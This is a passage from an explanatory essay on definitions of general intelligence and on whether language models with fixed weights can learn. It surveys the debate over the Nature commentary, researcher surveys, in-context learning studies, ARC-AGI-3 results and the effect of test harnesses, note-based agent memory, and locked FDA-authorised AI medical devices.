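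GPT-5's zero for storage makes its strict geometric mean across all ten abilities zero. A score of 10% for storage would raise that mean to about 49%, but would raise the ordinary total only from 57% to 58%. Neither change seems a sensible description of such a small improvement in memory. The profile of ten scores is more useful than any single number calculated from it.

GPT-5's 57% score is also out of date, because OpenAI has replaced the model several times since October 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-6.2's high score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that the gap in this ability, at least, has narrowed, but it doesn't show whether the model can remember things from one day to the next.

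### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks use a less demanding standard and conclude that existing language models meet it. They begin with the common idea that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth, across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can still recognise clear cases. For example, a human has general intelligence, but a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

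In much of their argument, they reject requirements that individual people would fail. No human knows everything or is good at every task, so they don't require this of a machine. They then look for evidence at three levels of increasing difficulty, which Johnson describes. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They judge that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is more than anyone demands of another person.

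They also answer a list of objections. They argue that intelligence doesn't need a body, because people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They argue that it doesn't need goals of its own either, because the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when consulted. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories too.

They answer the objection about learning by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a single year, so the amount of data a model needed in training doesn't affect how intelligent it is now. Chollet would reject this, because he regards the second player's faster progress as intelligence itself. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the gap in data between infants and models is too large for the comparison to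 hold. She argues that an infant learns a language from so little data that it must be recognising patterns, while a model relies on the sheer amount of data.

The chess comparison also leaves out the harder part of the objection, because both masters can still learn. If a rival surprises the slower one with a new opening today, he will be ready for it next month. A model with fixed weights is more like a master who plays superbly but will never remember another game. David Duffy, in the same discussion, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and says that such people can still be generally intelligent. This is a much better answer than the one about chess, because Duffy accepts that the ability is missing and denies that general intelligence requires it. His comparison does rely on people who learned for decades before they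 fell ill, though a defender of the models could reply that they also learned beforehand, in training.

### Critics of the *Nature* argument

Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, yet accuse people who ask for motor skills of bias in favour of humans. They could avoid this tension by limiting the definition to tasks that don't need a body, but then somebody has to decide what else to leave out. Nearly every human learns on the job, for example, and that doesn't need a body.

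A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that the models have vast amounts of data, memory and energy. The commenter compares crediting them with human-level intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and saying it flies like a bird. Chen and his co-authors, like Legg and Hutter, regard efficiency as separate from intelligence.

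Another commenter there asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. On this view, nothing in nature separates GPT-5 from GPT-4, or one person's conversation with GPT-5 from another person's an hour later. It is similarly hard to say what counts as the learner in Chollet's definition.

Marcus and his co-authors make the most sustained case against the commentary. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that the commentary weakens the term to mean good results on tests. Developers can train models on material that closely resembles a test, and the models may then fail on cases that differ only slightly from those in the test.

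They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from photographs that didn't, and the pigeons could then do the same with new ones. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

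The news study is the better evidence, because it found a difference in behaviour that a cruder comparison had missed. It therefore supports more probing tests of behaviour, and Chen and his co-authors could accept it without giving up their method. Marcus and his co-authors also cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of AGI, but that definition is based entirely on an agent's results, regardless of what goes on inside it.

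Later results have weakened some of their evidence. They played down the models' proofs of open problems in mathematics, arguing that the models mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous problems in the field. These solutions don't show whether the systems can remember what they did last week.

### Intelligence as no single thing

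The two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived. *Turing cycles (2026)*, a short reply to the *Nature* commentary, argues that the problem lies in the question. Human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The term "AGI" adds to the confusion. It came into use because companies had begun to call all sorts of machine learning "AI", and it suggests science-fiction robots, which is more than Chen and his co-authors mean by general intelligence.

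Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called terms like "intelligence" "suitcase words" because people pack many meanings into them but use them as if they had only one. His own predictions for AI covered many different abilities. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 he expected machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A person who can do one of these may be useless at the others, and at least two of them require physical skill.

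The roboticist Alan Winfield argues that intelligence is several things and that ranking all animals and robots on one scale is a mistake. He distinguishes four kinds: the intelligence of a body whose shape helps produce its behaviour, of a swarm, of an individual that responds and perhaps learns by trial and error, and of creatures that learn from each other. An ant colony can find a short path to food although no single ant could plan one, but it is hard to say whether the colony is more intelligent than a dog that learns to open a gate.

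According to the philosopher Aaron Sloman, what "intelligent" means depends on what it describes. "Efficient" works similarly, since an efficient engine uses little fuel and an efficient secretary answers letters promptly. The word is meaningful even though it doesn't refer to a single quantity that both have a lot of.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) gives pluralism a more exact form. Like Legg and Hutter, it defines general intelligence as success with many goals in many environments, but it argues that any single-number measure of this would be arbitrary. Leike and Hutter's result about reference machines supports this claim. If the paper is right, a brilliant system will sometimes fail at things that look obvious, and neither one silly mistake nor an excellent IQ test score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

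Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one system can be smarter than another, so some pluralists claim too much. The New Atlantis quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly as saying that intelligence has more than one dimension, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept". But a machine that beat every human at every mental ability would clearly be smarter than humans. Similarly, in the table of ten abilities, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven and tied on three, so it comes out ahead under any weighting that counts at least one of those seven. The comparison is difficult only when each side is better at something, as with GPT-5 and a well-educated adult.

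The abilities may also be less separate than pluralists suggest. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single IQ score has predictive value. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in AI, where many of a system's capabilities rise together with the amount of computation used to train it. Gaps can still remain, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when seven abilities improved but the score for memory storage stayed at zero.

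For a practical question, pluralism usually means replacing "intelligent" with something more specific. A dispatcher who asks whether a route optimiser is intelligent can ask instead whether it finds short routes, and whether it will find shorter ones next year. Both questions have clear answers. A commenter at Leiter Reports imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock, and people arguing over whether that is a game, an argument that would teach them nothing more about the aliens.

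### Surveys of researchers

If the choice of definition depends partly on usage, it helps to know what researchers mean by "intelligence". Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked people to rate published definitions, and 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with Wang's, even though it rules out most software. But people who agree with one definition may also agree with others that conflict with it, and a respondent could approve of "adaptation" without noticing that Wang's definition excludes a finished chess program. The respondents were also volunteers with an interest in the subject, so we can't assume they represent AI researchers as a whole.

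In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked respondents which criteria on a list were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". Between November 2024 and January 2025, they received 303 complete answers from researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current language models |
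|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem-solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Adaptability received 28 percentage points more support than goal achievement, but this doesn't establish that respondents favoured Wang's view over McCarthy's. The survey defined adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, which a system could do without changing at all. The criterion closest to learning was knowledge acquisition, which covered "learning, understanding or gaining knowledge and skills", so someone who thinks understanding matters and learning doesn't could have chosen it. Respondents also didn't have to say whether a criterion was necessary or merely relevant.

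Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. Senior researchers were the most sceptical group, and about 77% of them disagreed, while about 56% of students agreed. When respondents picked intelligent things from a list of living and artificial ones, they chose language models less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their own networks. The respondents were self-selected, and most were academics, mainly in north-western Europe and North America. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped when the questions moved from their background to intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find it hard to say what they mean by "intelligence".

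The 29% figure also reflects the models of two years ago, before GPT-5 and before any model did well on ARC-AGI-2. More than half the respondents said that language models lacked generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. Some of them may have changed their minds since, though their criteria have probably changed less. Even so, the survey can only show how researchers use the word "intelligence", and 62% of the respondents didn't believe that anyone had an adequate test for it.

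## Whether a model with fixed weights can learn

Every program that learns has a part that stays the same, because something has to turn its experience into changes. Wang's NARS keeps revising its beliefs, but it uses fixed inference rules that its designers wrote. A recommender may update its weights every few minutes, but its training algorithm doesn't change. Whether a program is "fixed" therefore depends on which part someone is describing.

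Suppose a bakery forecasts tomorrow's bread sales with a one-line program that averages the sales of every day so far. After days of 100, 110 and 120 loaves, it forecasts 110. If the bakery then sells 150, the forecast rises to 120. The program's rule for turning the whole sales history into a forecast stayed the same, but its answer to "how many loaves tomorrow?" changed because of the new sales. It is therefore correct to describe the program either as unchanged or as changed by experience. Legg and Hutter use the first description when they define an agent by a policy that takes in its entire history. Wang has the second in mind when he asks whether a system still solves a problem the way it used to.

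The same two descriptions fit a language model. Its output can be written as $F(w, h, x)$, where $w$ is the weights, $x$ is the current question, and $h$ is everything else in the input, such as earlier messages. $F$ and $w$ stay fixed during use, but the rule that maps questions to answers is $F$ with $w$ and $h$ filled in, so it changes whenever $h$ does.

A change in $h$ can even have the same effect as a change in the weights. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies an incoming 3 to give 6. If earlier messages raise the incoming number to 4, the result is 8, which is also what the model would get by leaving the 3 alone and raising the weight to 8/3. For a whole layer with weights $W$, let $a$ be the list of numbers that reaches it without the earlier messages and $a'$ the list that reaches it with them. Then

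$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W (a' - a)\, a^{\mathsf T}}{a^{\mathsf T} a}$$

The equivalent change, $\Delta W$, differs from one question to the next and nobody stores it, so this is only another way of describing the calculation. But it means that unchanged weights are weak evidence that the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

Taken too far, this reasoning would imply that any system whose output depends on its input can learn. The benefits-eligibility engine gives different answers for applicants with different incomes, but handling nine applicants doesn't make it better at handling the tenth. A system learns only if earlier experience makes it better at a task, and nobody can tell by inspecting a language model's weights whether it meets that condition.

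### Where an agent keeps what it has learned

A language-model agent can keep the effects of experience in its current input, in notes or in its weights, and the three differ mainly in how long they last.

| Where the change is | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | A user explains a rule, and the model applies it for the rest of the conversation | The conversation ends, or the harness cuts the explanation to save space |
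| Notes | The agent writes the rule in a file, and the harness supplies the file next time | Somebody deletes the file, or the agent doesn't look in it |
| Weights | The developer trains the model on records of its work | Later training overwrites it |

The agent that spent an hour on Monday finding out how to run a company's test suite kept the answer in notes. The notes helped on Tuesday only because the harness put them back into the model's input, where the model had to use them like anything else there. How much an agent can learn through notes therefore depends first on how much a model can learn within a single input.

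### In-context learning

*Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term "in-context learning" to a 2020 paper, where it meant a language model's ability to work out and perform a new task from a few examples or instructions in its input. *Nested Learning* uses the term more broadly, for any model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context.

Suppose a user makes up an operation called "plim", types that plim of 3 is 7, plim of 5 is 11, and plim of 10 is 21, and then asks for plim of 8. Software splits the text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers, which passes through many layers. In each layer, every position can draw information from earlier positions, so the position after the question can draw on the three examples. The weights determine what kind of information each position takes from earlier ones, and the examples determine the content of that information.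 The model then assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it has inferred the rule, which is to double the number and add one, "17" gets the highest probability.

If the user had instead typed that plim of 3 is 8, plim of 5 is 10 and plim of 10 is 15, the same weights should produce "13". In a new conversation with no examples, the model can only guess. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. They can propose a rule, check it against the examples and discard it if it fails. Each line they write becomes part of the input for the next.

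Critics object that the model had already learned the rule in training. Doubling and adding one must appear many times in its training data, so the examples may only determine which learned rule it applies. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) formalized this idea in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assumed that the training data mix many hidden tasks, and proved that under this assumption a model can perform one of those tasks well when given examples in its input. They concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it.

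But identifying a task can be a way of learning. The first plim example fits both "double and add one" and "add four", and the second rules out "add four". AIXI, Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, also works by elimination, so if elimination isn't learning, AIXI never learns. Chollet could more modestly object that a model with the right rule among its priors deserves little credit for finding it.

A model that could only identify familiar tasks would fail on a new one, which researchers can test. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a small case in which each task is a hidden set of five numbers, and the learner must predict outputs that depend on them. The training data contained only 16 tasks. Early in training, the learner treated every task as the average of the 16. It then moved towards a general method that also worked on new tasks. With more training,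 it memorised the 16 tasks, and its error on new ones rose again.

The behaviour in the last phase was the best strategy for the training objective. If only 16 tasks ever come up, the ideal learner assumes that any new example comes from one of them. The same learner learned new tasks from its input at one stage of training and only recognised old ones at another, so having fixed weights doesn't determine which of the two a model does.

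### Experiments on larger models

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a standard definition in learning theory. Roughly, a learner has learned a task if, after seeing examples, it will probably keep its error rate below a set limit on new cases, even when these come from a different distribution than the examples did. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner manages this, so in-context learning can qualify. How well models do it is a matter for experiment.

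De Wynter gave four language models from 2023 and 2024 up to 100 examples of each of nine tasks. One task was to determine whether a string of binary digits contained an even number of zeros. Others involved checking routes through mazes or working out a vending machine's balance. Invented alphabets kept the models from relying on their training on ordinary language. Each model made 1.89 million predictions in the main tests.

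The models did get better with more examples. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 of them, far more than the handful that people usually associate with in-context learning. The order of the examples hardly mattered once there were enough. The instructions hardly mattered either. When de Wynter replaced them with random words, accuracy came close to what it had been with sensible instructions. The models must therefore have got the task from the examples.

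The models did worse as the test cases became less like the examples, particularly when prompted to work step by step. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%, and on half the tasks, simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but is not robust.

Decision trees learn from data, so the comparison with them shows that the models learned poorly, not that they failed to learn. The study also left out models with built-in reasoning and allowed only one call to the model per question, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how today's systems perform. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, reach a similar middle position, finding that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training data but falls short of running an independent symbolic algorithm.

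*CL-bench* (2026) tests work closer to what people do in an office. Its 1,899 tasks require a model to learn new knowledge from supplied material and apply it. GPT-5.1, the best model tested at the time, solved only 23.7% of them. OpenAI has since released several more capable models. Much stronger evidence about in-context learning has come from a set of video games.

### Games without instructions

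ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games, in March 2026. ARC Prize's earlier tests gave the test-taker examples of a rule, but in these games the player has to find the rules by playing. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. AI models are told that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but not what counts as winning or what any key does. The games wait for the player's move, so quick reflexes don't help.

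As in the earlier tests, the designers left out words and cultural symbols and tried to make every game unlike existing ones. The first level is an easy introduction. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, so a player who retains nothing will get stuck. To guard against lucky guessing, the designers required that a million random moves never beat a level after the first. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, says that 110 of the games are private, and ARC Prize uses 55 of these to test commercial models.

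ARC Prize tested whether people could learn the games by paying 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. A later post on the study gives the number of participants as 458. They had one attempt at each game. Each game usually had about ten testers, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize summarises this as humans solving 100% of the games, but a typical person would not have finished them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, were successful, even though the public games are easier than the private ones. All ten testers who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between "100%" for people and "below 1%" for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize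 chose its measure to get a striking result. The complaint is fair about the 100%, but the AI scores were very low by any reasonable standard.

Those scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divides this by the AI's number and squares the result. If the median person needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more, so a system that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40%. An AI that beats the median gets a small bonus, which can offset a lower score on another level but can't raise the total above 100%.

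Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs to master it, which is close to the experience term in Chollet's formula. It also compares the AI with fairly good players, because each level's median excludes people who never finished that level.

### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the four frontier models tested, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. Their successors that spring, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 0.18% and 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games to find out why they scored so low. The models often identified what a key did, such as rotating an object, but not what the rotation was for. GPT-5.5 treated one game as a version of Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

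A model could even learn the wrong lesson from winning a level, so that experience changed its behaviour for the worse. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly concluding that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places, but it kept to the teleporting theory and never recovered.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI thought the test setup had put its model at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* objects that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model. OpenAI reported 38.3% when it kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting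 it off. Because OpenAI ran this test itself, the result isn't directly comparable with the official scores.

Chollet mostly accepted the objection. He said that a harness is off limits if it was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but that general settings available to every customer are "fair game". He recognised that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

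ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses it when the record gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
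|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It now says frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

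By November, several companies had models that scored near the top, but many smaller or cheaper models still scored very low. The table shows ARC Prize's published scores, and also includes those for ARC-AGI-2, the earlier test with coloured grids.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
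| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on the grids but almost 70 points apart on the games. Some of that gap may come from the harnesses, since the published list doesn't separate scores by harness. Still, finding a rule in three examples is evidently much easier than finding one through hundreds of moves while keeping track of past attempts. Fixed weights can't explain the low scores, because the models at the top of the table don't change their weights during a game either.

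### What the two harnesses show

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The harness affected the score more than the effort setting did, but this doesn't show that the harness did the learning.

Some harnesses do bring in outside knowledge. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested them on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize took this as evidence that hand-crafted strategies for some games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

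The Provider Adapter preserves what the model worked out earlier in the same game, but it doesn't supply any strategy. GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3% with similar settings in OpenAI's own run, so the quality of the model also matters. The most reasonable account is that Astra's ability to learn came from its weights, while what it learned about a particular game was in the record it built up as it played.

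In its notes on one game, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the lengths of moving parts, the positions of the controls and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize cautions that this test measured the model together with its tools, and that the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

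Oddly, the table shows that Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with a little. Perhaps, with its hidden reasoning switched off, it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carried forward. If so, it did better because its earlier thinking was available when it chose its next move.

Keeping the record also saved money. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter. Astra needed less experience than people did, but its computation cost far more than their time. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

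OpenAI might have trained Astra on similar games, as ARC Prize suspects developers did with its earlier puzzles, which would have given the model relevant priors. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones to make such practice less useful. Even with practice, Astra had to find out during play which key did what in a game it had never seen, so the high scores are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn within a session. They are weaker evidence about how much of its ability came from earlier training.

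### Why ARC Prize doesn't call the result AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says Astra is a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize also says it made clear at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

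Some of the publicity was less cautious. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributes the claim in its headline to the foundation. Chollet himself made the weaker claim that a rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, which he can still say without contradicting himself. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that he also argued at launch that an AGI shouldn't need task-specific guidance from people. The Provider Adapter doesn't seem to break that condition, because it offers no guidance about the task.

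In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the model's explicit symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he had spent years urging AI companies to adopt. He said the main question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems in open-ended, real-world tasks.

The games are also short, with the median human attempt taking 7.4 minutes. Astra had to remember what it learned on level two until level six, but an employee has to remember things for a year. ARC Prize sometimes calls the transfer from one level to the next "continual learning", though most researchers use that phrase for changes that last much longer.

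### Notes as a substitute for changing the weights

An agent could in principle extend this kind of learning over months by writing good notes. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, accept that notes are useful but deny that they are lasting learning by the model. They compare an agent with a person who writes a lesson in a diary. The diary helps only if the person thinks to open it and finds the right page, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. Every session begins with the same weights, so an agent that loses its notes also loses what it learned in earlier sessions.

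The point about deletion is weaker than it looks, because removing something shows where a system kept its learning, not whether it had learned. An agent also loses what it learned when its developer restores last month's weights, as does a person after certain brain injuries. The point about opening the diary is stronger, because an agent may have the right note and never look at it.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem about when notes fall short. Suppose a hospital has 100 medicines and its own unpublished rule for adjusting the doses when a patient takes two of them. There are 4,950 possible pairs. An agent with fixed weights answers correctly for any pair in its notes, and gets at most a share $\bar\alpha$ of the other pairs right by studying the cases it has. To be right about a share $1-\delta$ of all $N$ pairs, it needs at least

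$$n \ge \frac{1 - \delta - \bar\alpha}{1 - \bar\alpha}\, N$$

stored cases. If it gets 60% of unseen pairs right and the hospital wants 90% overall, it needs three quarters of the pairs, or 3,713 cases. With 200 medicines there are 19,900 pairs, and it needs 14,925. A system that learns the rule in its weights needs a number of cases that depends on how complicated the rule is, which may grow much more slowly.

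The result depends entirely on the 60% figure. If the agent can work out the rule from its notes and get 90% of unseen pairs right, the required number falls to zero. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a rule written in the notes can work perfectly for cases the agent has never seen. In the hospital example, one good sentence might replace thousands of stored cases. The theorem therefore matters for rules that a model can't work out from text in its input, or can't follow when they are written there.

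Xu and colleagues consider several ways notes might escape the limit. Longer inputs let a model study more cases at once, and the model may extract a general rule from them. Either could raise $\bar\alpha$ far enough to make the theorem irrelevant. Developers could also train the part of the harness that selects notes. If that part keeps improving with experience, Xu and colleagues count it as lasting learning even though the language model is frozen. This is a significant concession, because it means a product can learn durably without any change to the model inside it.

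The cited evidence is mixed. In one comparison, agents that stored their reflections in their weights did better than agents that stored them outside the weights, and the gap was larger on kinds of question they hadn't practised. In another, training a model on a few examples worked about as well on unfamiliar cases as putting the examples in its input, when the models and data were matched.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on an online forum, argues that notes may be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent would write a few short memories that it always sees, such as the language a company prefers, and detailed documentation that it consults when needed. Updating weights from a day's work tends to damage earlier abilities or teach the model very little, because a day supplies little data.

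According to the essay, many notes so far have been poor because they are hard to write. The model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself won't know, which means distinguishing what it learned today from what was already in its weights. It also has to predict how the copy will read the note. The essay suggests training this skill directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, other copies would use them on similar and unrelated tasks, and the reward would depend on how well all of them do, with a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note.

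A model's context window can hold weeks of memories. In the essay's example, a model can take in a million tokens and needs half of them for its task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them. The essay concedes that only the new model brings a gain in general intelligence. A commenter adds that notes published on the web can end up in the next model's training data, so some of them eventually influence the weights.

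Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the practical disagreement, though Xu and colleagues propose most of it. Several agents built on the same model would do the same work over many sessions, with equal experience and computing budgets. Some would keep records of past cases, some would keep summaries of the rules they had found, some would have their weights updated, and some would combine these methods. The researchers would then test the agents on problems that combine things they had met only separately. Xu and colleagues accept that their claim about performance fails in any field where agents with fixed weights consistently match agents whose weights are updated.

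They also want to test the agents with the relevant notes removed. That would help an employer who worries about lost files, but it can't show whether notes are enough, because an agent that relies on notes is bound to do badly without them. The results with notes matter more, especially as the work gets more complicated. If Xu and colleagues are right, agents with fixed weights should fall further behind as the number of things to combine grows. If better notes are enough, the gap should stay small, and it should shrink when a more capable model takes over the same files.

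## Which deployed systems learn in use, and how each definition classes them

A product can improve every month because engineers keep releasing new versions, even if the system inside it learns nothing. One way to distinguish learning from new releases is to imagine that the developers stop work for a month and leave everything running. The medical image classifier would classify scans on the last day exactly as it did on the first, while a recommender that updates its weights every ten minutes would have updated them more than 4,000 times.

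An agent with fixed weights could also improve over that month by keeping notes, and recent research counts this as learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning separately for neural networks, where experience has to change the weights, and for language-model agents, where it can change the weights, the lasting records in the harness, or both. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also treats memory and stored skills as places where a system can keep new abilities. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the goal as "increasing competence as the world changes", so a system that changes without getting better doesn't qualify.

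### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of medical devices that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026 (Laurent, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*), though the FDA cautions that it isn't comprehensive.

In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. This follows from how the FDA approves them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change the device later generally has to file again.

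Since 2023, the FDA has approved some changes to devices in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what effects they could have. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

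Even a device with a plan doesn't necessarily learn from its patients. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Its makers retrained it and tested it on data from patients not included in the training. The new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. The version hospitals then received was locked, like the one before it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

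The 5.4% is therefore the share of devices whose makers may make certain changes without asking the regulator again. The share that learn by themselves is presumably much smaller, and could be zero. But medical devices are a poor guide to other software, because a company that runs a shopping app can retrain its model without asking a regulator.

Developers of general-purpose language models mostly keep the weights fixed too. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that most providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

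### Systems that learn from their users

Jain describes a different approach at Cursor, a programming editor. Its Tab model suggests edits that programmers can accept or ignore, and Cursor trains the model on their responses. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

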